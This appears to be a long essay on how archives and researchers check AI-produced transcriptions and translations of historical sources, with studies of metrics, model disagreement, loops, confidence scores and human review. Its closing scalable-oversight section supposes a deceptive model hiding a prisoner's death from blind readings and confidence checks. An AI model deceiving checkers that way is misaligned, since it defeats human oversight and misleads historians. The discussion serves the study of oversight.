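| System | Mean CER | Median CER | Median WER | Median precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 20.1% | 9.4% | 23.9% | not given |
| Tesseract, then trained corrector | 30.3% | 10.8% | 15.5% | 92.6% |
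| GPT-4o, from the image | 9.2% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.2, from the image | 7.3% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 96.5% |

The corrector increased the character error rate (CER) of Tesseract's text. Yet Backer and Hyman found that the best correctors raised precision by more than 30 percent, and that name-finding software also did better on the corrected text. They argue that precision suits historians, who are used to gaps in their sources but not to fabrications.

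But precision doesn't penalise missing text, such as the omitted deaths in the Havana prison registers, so an output of one correct word would score 100%. It also ignores word order, so it can't detect when a model swaps the names of the accused and the witness.

### Do translation scores react to serious errors?

Automatic scores could not distinguish excellent translations of Galen from good ones. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors affect such scores.

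Three experts read model translations of 150 difficult passages and listed eight kinds of error that could mislead a scholar. The team then copied translations by GPT-4o-mini and put one such error in each copy, which gave 1,031 pairs of original and damaged translations. A useful metric should score the original higher. Another 334 pairs contained harmless changes, such as adding a name's Chinese characters, which a metric should tolerate.

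The team tested 13 versions of six metrics. Alongside BLEU, chrF and COMET, these included XCOMET and MetricX24, which are also neural networks trained on human ratings, and GEMBA, which asks a GPT model for a grade. These are the metrics that reliably reacted to each error, by the paper's account:

| Error | Example | Metrics that reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subject or object | "Zi Lu then said" becomes "Then said" | COMET, XCOMET, MetricX24 |
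| Wrong word | "Crow" becomes "pigeon" | XCOMET, MetricX24, GEMBA |
| Wrong pronoun | "He might" becomes "I might" | MetricX24, and GEMBA less strongly |
| Modern sense of an old word | "Looking very serious" becomes "looking very colorful" | One version of MetricX24 |
| Wrong tense | "I am not known" becomes "I was not known" | None |
| Wrong title | "Duke" becomes "king" | None |
| Modern Chinese instead of English | The whole sentence | All except MetricX24 and one version of XCOMET |

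MetricX24 did best overall, but it did not penalise translation into the wrong language, an error anyone could spot without a metric. Nearly all of the metrics tolerated the harmless changes. They also scored the original higher than a jumble of its words or an unrelated translation, so they can detect a translation that has failed completely.

The method may make some metrics look worse than they are. To compare metrics with different scales, the team converted each metric's score changes to standard scores, which normally involves subtracting that metric's average change. A result below zero would then mean that this error changed the metric's score less than the average error did, not that the damaged version scored higher. The chrF results fit this explanation. They are below zero for every error except translation into Chinese, which removes almost all of the shared characters and so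 raises the average. If this explanation is right, the study shows that a wrong title changes the scores less than other errors do, which is a weaker finding than that the metrics fail to detect it.

Even so, the test was easier than the task an archive faces. Each sentence had an undamaged version for comparison, whereas a reader has only one translation and its score. A score of 80 could result from a wrong title or just an unusual style. Most of the 13 versions also need a published translation as a reference, which an archive doesn't have for an unpublished letter.

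### Comparing three models

A more promising method, which needs no ground truth, is to compare the outputs of two models. If they differ on a word, at least one is wrong, so a person can check only the places where they differ.

*When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* tests this on the fifty English documents from the fur trade. Humphries started with Gemini 3 Pro's transcription, which had 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting differences in capitals and punctuation. He then had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same images, and flagged every word where either differed from Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 374 flags, 106 marked real errors.

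recall = 106 / 139 = 76%

precision = 106 / 374 = 28%

Here, precision is the share of flags that marked a real error. For the other 268 flags, Gemini 3 Pro was right and a checker was wrong. The flags cover only about 4% of the text, and Humphries's software shows each one beside the matching part of the image so that a person can settle it in a few seconds. After corrections, the word error rate (WER) under the looser score fell from 1.33% to 0.33%, or about one error every two pages.

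Under strict scoring, the word error rate fell only from 4.42% to 3.53%, so an editor preparing a diplomatic transcription would still have to correct most of the errors.

The number of flags also grows with the collection. The test produced about seven per page, so an archive with 3 million similar pages would have more than 20 million to check. At five seconds each, that would take about 30,000 hours. Proofreading every word would take far longer, but few archives could spare even that much time, and most would have to reserve the method for their most important documents.

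Comparing models to find errors also depends on having several good ones. A reader who transcribes Polish handwriting told Humphries that no other company's model comes close to Gemini at this task, so he can only compare one Gemini model with another.

#### The errors that all three models made

The comparison missed 33 errors. About a third were modernised or corrected spellings, including the "Moose" that all three models wrote for "Mooss". Another third were page numbers or damaged words, where the models often marked the damage differently from the ground truth, as with "pow" for "pow[er]". The rest included three misread dates or numbers.

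Humphries describes most of the 33 as effectively typos and says that none would change the meaning. That seems fair for the spellings, unless the reader is studying spelling. It is less convincing for the dates and numbers, because a wrong date can look as plausible as the right one and may be the only fact a researcher takes from the page.

If the models made their errors independently, far fewer would have survived. Suppose each checker repeated any given error of Gemini 3 Pro's 5% of the time, regardless of what the other checker did:

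139 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.35

The comparison would then have missed about a third of an error, but it missed 33. Even 5% is a high estimate, because a checker that misreads a word independently would usually misread it differently.

The results for different combinations of checkers show where the dependence comes from:

| Checkers | Errors found, of 139 | Words flagged | Flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
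| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74 (53%) | 211 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89 (64%) | about 280 | 32% |
| Both | 106 (76%) | 374 | 28% |
| Both and GPT-5.5 | about 121 (87%) | about 800 | about 15% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated 65 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors (47%) and Claude repeated 50 (36%). If the two checkers had repeated errors independently, about 23 errors would have survived both checks. Most of the surviving errors therefore remain because each checker tends to make the same mistakes as Gemini 3 Pro, and about ten more remain because the two checkers tend to fail on the same words.

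Some shared errors are unavoidable, because a blotted word is hard for any reader. But illegibility doesn't explain why models modernise spellings written in clear ink. The companies that make these models all train them on mostly modern text, so the models favour the same modern spellings.

Gemini 3.5 Flash also makes fewer errors than Claude on these pages, but it found fewer of Gemini 3 Pro's errors than Claude did. Both Gemini models come from the same company. A checker that tends to make different errors from the model it checks may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that tends to make the same errors, although one test on fifty documents can't establish this as a rule. Claude may also have found more errors partly because it disagreed more often.

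By extension, the same reasoning supports using checkers that hardly rely on language at all. FromThePage imagines comparing an expert's transcript with one by an "illiterate" copyist, who has no expectations about the next word, and suggests that handwriting recognition software could serve as the copyist if its errors differ from the expert's. Traditional recognizers rarely turn an altered word back into the normal one, so they should be good at exposing cases like "Moose". But they also make many more errors. Transkribus's Text Titan I got almost 20% of the words in these documents wrong, so using it as the checker would have flagged roughly 2,000 words instead of 374. A more practical version might show a person only the differences where the vision-language model has written the more common spelling.

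### Asking one model five times

An archive with only one model can compare that model's output with itself. *Where the Readings Disagree* (Mattingly, 2026) describes a small program that does this for medieval manuscripts. Its model has 0.8 billion parameters, was trained on about 33,000 manuscript pages and can run on a laptop, so archives that can't send their pages to an outside company could use it.

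A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same transcription every time. Mattingly's program therefore lets the model choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, at a moderate temperature of 0.7. It then works through four steps:

1. The model transcribes the page five times.
2. The program picks the transcription with the smallest total difference from the other four as its reference.
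3. It aligns each of the others with the reference, character by character.
4. It scores each word by the share of runs that wrote exactly that word in that place, and flags any word below 50%.

Mattingly first tried it on a page from a Latin Gospel book of the late tenth century, written in the clear, rounded script that the model handles best. The mean agreement was 89%. All five runs agreed on 71 of the 96 words, and agreement was below 50% for 11 words. On one line, *Dñe.*, an abbreviation of *Domine* ("Lord"), scored 20%, meaning that none of the other four runs matched the reference. He also ran the program on two pages in Old English, a language absent from the model's training manuscripts.

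These percentages measure how often the runs agree, not how often they are right. The method finds words where the model is torn between readings, and a model is not torn about every word that it gets wrong. In the earlier worked example, the model gave "Moose" a probability of 98%. The chance that five runs would all write "Moose" is then

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

In most of the remaining cases, one run in five would differ and "Moose" would score 80%, too high for a flag.

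In Aslander's test, a model's repeated readings often agreed on the wrong answer. He had the model read each of 100 Luhmann cards three times and took a majority vote. The vote had a CER of 17.0%, compared with 16.3% for a single reading, and was less accurate than the single reading on 66% of the cards. The three readings agreed 89.9% of the time, about as often as Mattingly's five. The project also gave the model the text of related cards to help it guess difficult words. If all three readings of a card used the same related text, it could have pushed them towards the same wrong guess.

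Voting is a more ambitious use of repeated readings than flagging because it changes the text without human review. Aslander's result is strong evidence against using voting on his cards, but a proofreader might still have found it useful to know where his readings differed.

Transcribing a different photograph of the same page can also give a different reading. Source Library, a digital library of old books, compared its transcriptions of pages for which it had two scans, and treats the rate of disagreement as a lower bound on the error rate. Half of the pairs were at least 98.2% similar. A second scan may make an unclear letter legible, but the model has the same prior for both scans and can repeat errors that come from it.

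### Identical inventions

Repeated readings can agree even when the text is mostly invented. Source Library has more than 17,000 books and too few proofread texts to measure error rates on most of them, so it tested whether consistency between readings could replace ground truth. It ran three Hebrew pages through Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite three times each, with the temperature at zero. The model gave identical output for each page every time, but most of the text was invented.

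For a page from a manuscript of the *Key of Solomon*, a book of magic, one model wrote almost 16,000 characters, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 600. The longer output began with plausible instructions for making a ring and then repeated a sentence about a great secret hidden from the wise. Gemini 3 Flash gave three different readings of the page, all of a believable length, so choosing the more consistent model would have meant choosing the wrong one.

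When Source Library raised the temperature to 0.3, Flash Lite's agreement on the Hebrew pages fell from 100% to 33%, the lowest possible score for three runs. Identical output at a temperature of zero mostly shows that the software is repeatable, so anyone using repeated readings as a check needs to allow some randomness. Even then, disagreement is hard to interpret if the program compares whole pages. On Sanskrit pages, for example, Gemini 3 Flash was only 44% consistent, but its readings shared more than 98% of their characters.

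Length was a better warning. A later test included the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. This table gives the number of characters that each model wrote:

| Hebrew page | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asis rimonim*, manuscript | 660 | 17,868 | 16,400 |
| *Sefer ha-bahir*, printed 1651 | 619 | 4,502 | 640 |
| *Key of Solomon*, manuscript | 599 | 12,050 | 10,165 |

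Source Library recommends checking any page for which one model writes at least five times as much as another. It also found that Gemini 3 Flash had been reasoning before it answered, while the other two had not. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output for the *Key of Solomon* page dropped from 10,117 characters to 1,009. Adding a high-resolution image reduced it to 566. Humphries and Leddy, by contrast, got the best results on English handwriting with the least reasoning. Reasoning may help a model escape a loop on a page it can barely read, even if it worsens the results on pages it can read well.

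Source Library's own examples cast doubt on its claim that reasoning is the cure. Gemini 3 Flash's version of the page describes a silver disc engraved with divine names and worn around the neck. Gemini 3.1 Pro's version, written with reasoning, describes pottery vessels, a copper seal and a piece of lead tied to a sick person's arm. Unless the two models transcribed different parts of the page, at least one version is mostly wrong. Both are of normal length, so they would pass the length check, and Source Library had no ground truth to decide between them.

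#### Catching endless repetition

Loops are the easiest of these failures to detect. Van Strien (2026), in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*, found that 19 of the 26 models on the natural history leaderboard got stuck in a loop on at least one page. The worst model got stuck on more than 6% of pages.

Van Strien's first two checks look for pages that stopped at the model's maximum output length. The third uses only the saved text. Repeated text compresses very well, so the check compresses the last 500 characters, as a zip program would, and flags the page if they shrink to less than 30% of their original size. It caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. He chose the thresholds on the same pages, so these figures somewhat overstate the check's accuracy, but results were similar on a second collection, where it caught 392 of 412 loops.

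Most of the false flags he inspected there were tables with many empty cells. Indexes with long rows of dots can also be falsely flagged, and the check misses loops in which a number goes up each time. A page can also reach the maximum length without looping. Of 190 newspaper pages that reached it, more than half had more text than the limit allowed.

Given a blank page from a Russian entomology journal of 1881, one model wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times. The compression check easily catches this repetition. But three other models each wrote the sentence just once on a blank page. No loop check would flag them, and a comparison of those three outputs would count the sentence as confirmed.

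### Confidence scores

Many traditional recognizers attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each word. In *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, Bubula, Baierer and colleagues tested whether the Berlin State Library could use these scores to estimate quality across its collections. They compared Tesseract's average word confidence with its actual word error rate on three sets of historical pages that had a ground truth. The correlations were −0.94, −0.95 and −0.84, meaning that pages with lower confidence tended to have more errors. The correlations for another recognizer, Eynollah, were weaker, at −0.50 and −0.81.

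The team then looked at Tesseract's confidence on almost 5 million pages of German books. It averaged 0.785, rising from 0.665 for fifteenth-century books to 0.883 for twentieth-century ones. These scores show which books most need a different recognizer, and no library could proofread enough pages to find this out directly.

Turning confidence into an error rate takes more care. The paper gives the line that best fits each set of pages. For the Tesseract model that read the 5 million pages, it is

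WER = 1.565 − 1.652 × confidence

At a confidence of 0.785, this line gives a WER of about 27%. The line for another set, read by a different Tesseract model, gives about 8% at the same confidence. A library that used the second line instead of the first would underestimate its WER by a factor of more than three. Each recognizer therefore needs its own ground truth, preferably from the same kind of book.

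The correlations also concern averages, so they can help identify a bad page or book but not the wrong word on a good page. A vision-language model's token probabilities include the language prior, so they are not equivalent to confidence scores. In the worked example, the model would assign "Moose" a probability of 98%.

Flagging every word that is missing from a dictionary works no better. One large collection of Old French texts has 36 forms of *cheval* ("horse"), and few periods have a complete dictionary of their spellings. If a document has the spelling "Mooss", a check against a modern dictionary flags the correct transcription and accepts the incorrect "Moose".

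A chatbot can also flag uncertain readings. In Dan Cohen's newsletter Humane Ingenuity, Gemini's notes on the George Boole letter give "Davis", "Davin" or "Savin" as possible readings of one name. Such alternatives are useful to an editor, but nobody seems to have measured how many of Gemini's errors its notes flag. Its note on the Carroll letter defended a deletion that was not on the page.

### Letting a model correct the text

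If software can find an error, it might also be able to fix it through post-correction, with no person reviewing the changes.

Early results from automatic correction were poor. In *Post-correction of Historical Text Transcripts with Large Language Models*, Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on eight collections of faulty transcripts. The models saw only the text, not the images, and usually made it worse, even with the best prompt. The noisiest transcripts were damaged least and sometimes improved, but the models rarely left nearly perfect ones intact. When the team read about 2,500 of the results, they found that the models had often invented text and that the GPT models had a slight tendency to paraphrase. Similarly, a system for correcting transcriptions of Greek manuscripts improved 11% of the flawed ones and altered 80% of the flawless ones (Pavlopoulos,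 2023).

A year later, Backer and Hyman found that GPT-4o, given only Tesseract's text, cut the median WER on the Gompers letters from 23.9% to 7.6%. They attributed the difference from Boros and colleagues' results mainly to the newer model. The documents may matter as much, since twentieth-century business letters in English are much closer to a model's training data than Byzantine Greek is. GPT-4o did even better when it read the images itself.

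Specialist recognizers can also benefit from being paired with a language model. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) uses this combination to transcribe heavily abbreviated Latin court rolls, and reports a word error rate of 2 to 7% in its case studies. The last step of the workflow regularises names and suggests alternatives for doubtful ones. The alternatives show readers which names are uncertain, but regularising a name can remove the spelling that a family historian needs. Results for Russian, Greek and Arabic have been mixed, depending on the model, the quality of the first transcription and whether the model could see the image.

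Automatic correction now helps the best transcriptions least. Humphries used to improve his results by giving a transcription and its image to another model to correct. He reports in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* that with the newest models, this adds about as many errors as it removes and often raises the error rate.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a model fixes half of the wrong words that it sees and spoils 1% of the right ones. These rates are invented, and the page has 200 words:

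| | Poor transcription | Good transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words before | 40 | 3 |
| Fixed | 20 | 1.5 |
| Spoiled | 1.6 | about 2 |
| Wrong words after | about 22 | about 3.5 |

The same model nearly halves the errors in the poor transcription but adds errors to the good one. At these rates, correction stops helping once fewer than about 2% of the words are wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on the English pages is already below that under the looser score. A model would still be useful there only if it very rarely spoiled a correct word.

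The remaining errors are also the ones a second model is most likely to share. It is unlikely to change "Moose", and it may "correct" a correctly copied "Mooss" too. Humphries now uses the other models only to flag words, and a person decides whether to change them. A bad suggestion then takes a few seconds of someone's time instead of putting a new error in the text.

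## How can people check sources that few can read?

Eleven million pages of medieval English court records are online, but only a few dozen scholars can use them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the pages hold at least 220 million lines. An expert on their team needs about 15 minutes to check a careful transcription of 15 lines, or one minute per line:

220,000,000 / 60 ≈ 3.7 million hours

Forty scholars, each checking for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 46 years. Machine transcriptions would probably take longer to check, because the 15-minute figure comes from two experts checking each other's work.

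Anyone can upload a photograph of a case to the team's website, get a Latin transcription, and have Gemini correct the transcription and translate it into English. A law student who does this gets readable English but can't check it against the photograph.

Archives have handled this shortage of checkers in opposite ways. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a system for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library that adds processed records to its search index before anyone has reviewed them. Archivists correct them afterwards. That seems reasonable if readers can see which records a person has checked. The more cautious *Lighthouse* team cleaned up older OCR for its civil rights archive rather than use language models' transcripts as the main source, even though the OCR for one printed page contained only two words. Readers can't tell that a fluent transcript has a wrong name in it the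 way they can tell that a two-word one is incomplete.

### Which errors can a non-expert find?

Someone who can't read a document can still compare its layout with the output. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln test on a tree-planting form, Copilot added columns for age and size that the form doesn't have, and left out the trees. A person can find these mistakes without knowing forestry or being able to read old handwriting.

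People can also check a transcription in a language they don't know by comparing its letters with the original. *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (2023) timed people correcting software's transcriptions of Kwak'wala, an Indigenous language of British Columbia. Readers unfamiliar with the language and its script could do the work, but those who already knew something of both took about 40% less time.

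| Error | Can a non-expert find it? |
|---|---|
| Missing line or marginal note | Usually, by matching every line on the image to a line of output |
| Extra name in a list | Usually, by counting the names |
| Wrong digit | Often, by comparing it with clear digits elsewhere on the page |
| Modernized spelling | Only if they can make out the individual letters |
| Abbreviation expanded to the wrong word | Rarely, because the missing letters are not on the page |
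| Wrong meaning in a translation | No, as with the hidden errors in the Galen translations |

Medieval court hands make even letter-by-letter comparison difficult. Scribes wrote *i* as one short vertical stroke, *n* and *u* as two, and *m* as three, with little to separate one letter from the next. The word *minimum* is 15 nearly identical strokes. A non-expert could count them, but would need to know Latin to divide them into letters.

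Expertise in reading these documents is also narrow. One member of Zhang's team was trained in old handwriting, but mainly in medieval English and non-legal Latin. A case that took his colleagues an hour could take him several, and he had to keep asking them about legal abbreviations.

The choice of software affects how much a checker can do. Zhang and colleagues trained two recognizers that got a similar share of words right. One, TrOCR, guessed more readily, so its wrong words had fewer correct letters and gave readers fewer clues to the right word.

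### The Havana workflow

The project transcribing the Havana prison registers has one researcher in Havana and three in Glasgow. Sanjurjo calls their approach "verification by design", meaning that the team expects the model to make errors and organises the work so that people will find them.

The team starts with blind double readings, which are two readings of the same page made without reference to each other. Differences between them can reveal misread words and, more importantly for these registers, missing lines. In the earlier example, a model drops ten of 50 notes recording a prisoner's death. A second reading that dropped a fifth of the notes at random would miss only about two of those ten. But if the same model produced both readings and skipped notes because of where they sit on the page, the second could miss all ten. Sanjurjo doesn't say whether people, models or both do the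 readings.

The team also records confidence separately for each field, such as name, age or offence. If a whole entry had one score, a very clear name could hide a doubtful age. With separate scores, a checker can see that the age is doubtful, but could still miss a wrong value that has a high score. The checker could also miss a second offence that the model left out, unless someone also records confidence that the field is really empty.

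A third safeguard separates what someone read on the page from what they inferred, and attaches the evidence for each inference. In the imaginary entry for José Morales, "Fever, to the infirmary" would go in one field and his recovery in the other, with his later release as evidence. This prevents people who copy the data from recording a sensible guess as fact. It works less well for words that a model invents while transcribing, because the transcription may include a guess at a blotted word without marking it as a guess.

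When people correct a value, they log the correction and keep the earlier version. If an editor wrongly changes an unusual surname that the model had copied accurately, a later reader can find the model's reading and restore it. The log can't help with errors that nobody noticed.

Finally, the database stores the model, its version, the date and whether a person has verified the value alongside each value. This limits the damage once someone finds an error, though it doesn't detect errors either. If the team learns that one version often confuses two digits, it can find every value from that version and check those first. The team can also see whether an apparent change in the registers coincides with a change of model.

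Sanjurjo reports no error rate for the workflow, and says that the models' biases on Hispanic colonial records remain largely unmeasured. He also mentions no step in which someone starts from the image and looks for each line in the transcription, although he considers omission the typical failure. A simple extra check would be to count the entries and marginal notes on each page before seeing any output, which someone could do without being able to read Spanish.

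#### A similar workflow with a measured result

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, tested a related method on printed directories of French doctors. Two models extract the data from a page, and the program accepts any field where their outputs match. A person uses the image to resolve the rest. A second person does the same with two other models, and a final reviewer resolves any differences between the two results.

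Yi tested this on one page of 380 fields, which two people had also transcribed without help from a model:

| Stage | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, separately | 8.7% and 4.4% |
| After the first person | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4, separately | 6.9% and 14.1% |
| After the second person | 0.8% |
| After the final reviewer | 0.3% |

Two errors remained. This is encouraging, especially as the final reviewer, who was also the second person, had only intermediate French. The comparison also showed that the first person had accidentally left one doctor's entry blank.

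Yi's method depends on the models making independent errors. If they do, fewer than one in 250 of the fields on which the first pair agree should be wrong. But three models shared 33 errors on the English test pages, which shows that this assumption can fail badly. As a safeguard, Yi's design has a person check a random sample of the agreed fields, which would also suit Havana. Without this check, nobody would know how often the models agree on a wrong answer. That matters more in large collections, since agreement settled over 85% of the 13,595 fields in Yi's full dataset.

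#### Are blind readings always better?

Blind reading keeps people from copying each other's mistakes, but also from learning from each other. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues compared blind and collaborative transcription in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, using letters from an anti-slavery collection in Boston. On Zooniverse, a website for public research projects, some volunteers transcribed each line independently, while others could see and edit earlier volunteers' versions.

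On 14 of the 19 test pages, the text from volunteers who saw earlier versions was closer to an expert's transcription than the text from volunteers who didn't. Some of this advantage came from software, because on the three pages with the largest gaps, the program that combined the volunteers' answers had wrongly merged separate lines. Other volunteers wrote the earlier versions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the first draft comes from a language model.

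### Do people miss errors in fluent drafts?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The best evidence on how this affects people checking a model's output against a source comes from company reports rather than archives.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and put errors in some of them. The participants' success depended heavily on the kind of error:

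| Error in the suggested value | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Changed digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong cell | 77% |
| A value that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People missed almost one in five changed digits even with the right number on the screen. The rules were on the screen too, but participants had to understand them to spot the third kind of error. A palaeographic error that can only be spotted with knowledge of Latin abbreviations is probably more like the third kind than the first. The experiment used only ten tables, so the percentages depend a lot on which ones the researchers chose.

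Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. When participants had to type the correct value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An archive that mainly wants to find errors could still let volunteers flag a doubtful word without asking them for a better reading.

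Every participant saw a suggestion, so the study can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes by reading the tables unaided. No controlled study seems to have tested this with historical documents and fluent model drafts. Zooniverse has asked volunteers to correct machine transcriptions of handwriting, but its account of those trials gives no error rates.

#### Evidence from speech and from volunteers

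People who correct automatic transcripts of speech also leave many errors. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups correcting live transcripts lowered the word error rate only from 9.3% to 6.2%.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested whether confidence scores help people find errors in speech transcripts. Across nine speech recognizers, the scores missed about half of the errors, and about half of the words they flagged had been transcribed correctly. In a second test, 36 people corrected transcripts with and without underlining of low-confidence words. They removed 47% of the errors without underlining and 48% with it. They were more likely to edit underlined words, so the underlining affected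 where they looked but not how accurate the final text was.

These people had to keep up with a recording they couldn't replay. Someone checking a manuscript can look at a word for as long as they like, so they should do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Havana's confidence scores will improve accuracy on their own.

The transcription platform FromThePage replaces low-confidence words in its AI drafts with emoji placeholders, according to its *Make Transcription Easier with AI that Works for You*. A volunteer then has to read those words from the image, with no suggestion to accept. Words that the model gets wrong with high confidence still appear in the draft without a placeholder.

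Checking may also become less careful over time. For *Engaging with AI in Crowdsourced Digitization of Ancient Texts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 volunteers who correct AI readings of ancient texts. Many were sceptical at first but came to trust the software and changed how they checked it. Some learned characters from its suggestions, and some were misled by its errors. It is sensible to trust a tool more as it proves accurate, but people may then check least when the remaining errors are hardest to see.

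Skimming is also tempting because it saves time. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) found that editors spent far more time reading a draft than fixing its errors. Even perfect drafts would have saved only about 4% of the time that manual transcription took. If that holds for manuscripts, an archive that reports saving a lot of time with AI drafts may have saved much of it by reading less carefully.

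#### Do experts do better?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks.

This is reassuring for a historian checking a collection they know well, but less so for family historians and volunteers. Many archives use AI because they have too few experts.

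### Who builds the tools, and for what purpose?

Many of the companies that develop OCR software want text for training AI models, so they have little reason to care about period spelling. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), by the library researcher Chloë Farr and two colleagues, AI developers used up the text available on the web and got poor results from training on AI-generated text. They then turned to scanned documents, which required better OCR. The title of the paper that introduced olmOCR describes the aim as unlocking "trillions of tokens in PDFs".

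Farr argues that the output of such tools is often of little use in the humanities, where most people want searchable archives. Humanities research and language model training also require different kinds of accuracy. A transcription that changes "imploy" to "employ" is probably just as good for training a language model, but not for a historian of spelling. This may help explain why developers haven't put more effort into stopping models from modernizing text, although nobody has shown that it does.

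Archives still benefit from this investment. Some companies release their models openly, so an archive can run them on its own computers and adapt them. Some newer models also make checking easier. Hunyuan OCR gives the position of each word on the page, which lets software highlight a word on the image when a reader searches for it. These positions could also help find omissions, since the model may have skipped any handwriting outside the marked areas.

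Tools made for historians have commercial limits too. Transkribus charges for use beyond a free allowance and keeps the models that customers train on their own documents, so an archive that has spent months correcting training pages can't take the resulting model elsewhere.

### Is this a test of scalable oversight?

AI researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. It means supervising work that the supervisor can't fully judge, for example when the work requires knowledge the person checking it lacks, or when a system produces it too fast for them to keep up.

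Researchers use *sandwiching* experiments to study this before AI systems surpass all experts. They choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than specialists. The participants do the task with the model's help, and the researchers judge the results against the specialists' answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered hard questions by chatting with an unreliable model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people and model together did better than either alone, but adds that other research has found the benefits of such teamwork depend heavily on the task.

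Another method is debate, in which models argue for and against an answer and a weaker judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports it, but also cites a study of four oversight games, including debate, that all worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate did best for a given gap in ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank the main methods for AI systems in real use.

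#### What archives have in common with it

The sandwich already exists in archives, where a law student can't read a court roll, a model can partly read it, and a palaeographer reads it well. The student really needs the text, and the model makes mistakes without researchers planting them. Most importantly, the palaeographer can consult the original page and often settle whether a word is *diabolus* or *diaconus*, so researchers can find out whether a method of checking led the student to the right answer.

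Archives could also fill a gap in the research on debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes an earlier study in which debate was no better than just asking for an answer when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. That study tested this only with the same model as judge and debater. In an archive, the judge has the whole page but lacks the skill to read it. Two models that disagree about a word could each point to the strokes that support their reading, and a non-expert could try to decide between them. But Gemini wrote false but persuasive notes about the Carroll letter, so a model might also persuade the non-expert of a wrong reading.

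#### Where the comparison fails

Most of the checks that archives use assume that a model's errors are not designed to get past the checker. A transcription model has no reason to deceive anyone about what a prison register says, but much of scalable oversight research is about systems that might try to deceive people. A model trying to hide a prisoner's death could omit it from both blind readings, give the remaining fields high confidence and label invented text as read. The Havana workflow was designed to catch mistakes, and success at that would be weak evidence that it could catch deliberate deception.

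Failure would be more informative than success. If people miss a swapped name that nobody tried to hide, even with the image of the document in front of them, they are unlikely to do better when a system chooses which names to swap.

An expert can check a transcription against the original page, but many of the decisions that AI systems make can't be checked this way. For example, there is no record to consult on whether a plan will turn out well. Even in archives, the page doesn't resolve every question, since a blot may permanently hide a word and specialists still disagree about some of the minerals Galen mentions.

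### Choosing problems whose answers can be checked

One response to the shortage of experts is to give models problems whose right answers are easy to recognise. In September 2026, Breen urged AI companies and research funders to pair groups of historians with the most capable models. He proposed that they work on problems that experts have already identified, with digitised sources and, most importantly, solutions that can be clearly proved or disproved. He thinks this last condition helps explain why AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in the humanities.

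Codebreaking is best suited to this kind of checking because experts can confirm a solution without following how the model found it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deciphered a German army message of 10 July 1941 that earlier attempts had failed to decipher. The right Enigma settings turn such a message into readable German, and wrong ones almost always produce nonsense.

People couldn't trace all of Astra's sources in this case. Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptology, reports that Astra apparently found an announcement on his website about related messages in the German federal archives. Astra also cited two files that are not on the site and a private collection that he can't identify. The decryption can be correct even if nobody knows where the model found its clues, but a historian who wants to cite those sources still has to find them.

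Breen's other examples are harder to prove. He used Astra to identify a French alchemical text that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. A reader of both languages can check the match by comparing the passages, but it takes more work to establish that nobody had noticed it before, and Breen says only that it seems new. Astra also classified a supposedly coded book by the Elizabethan occultist John Dee as almost entirely nonsense syllables. Breen finds this convincing, but someone could still disprove it by deciphering the book, however many earlier attempts had failed.

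Some archival documents contain details that can be checked against each other. In an Albany merchant's daybook, the price and total showed that "145" meant 14 pounds 5 ounces of sugar. In a diary, the day of the week has to match the date. Someone who can't read the handwriting could use these checks to find a wrong figure, though not a wrong surname.
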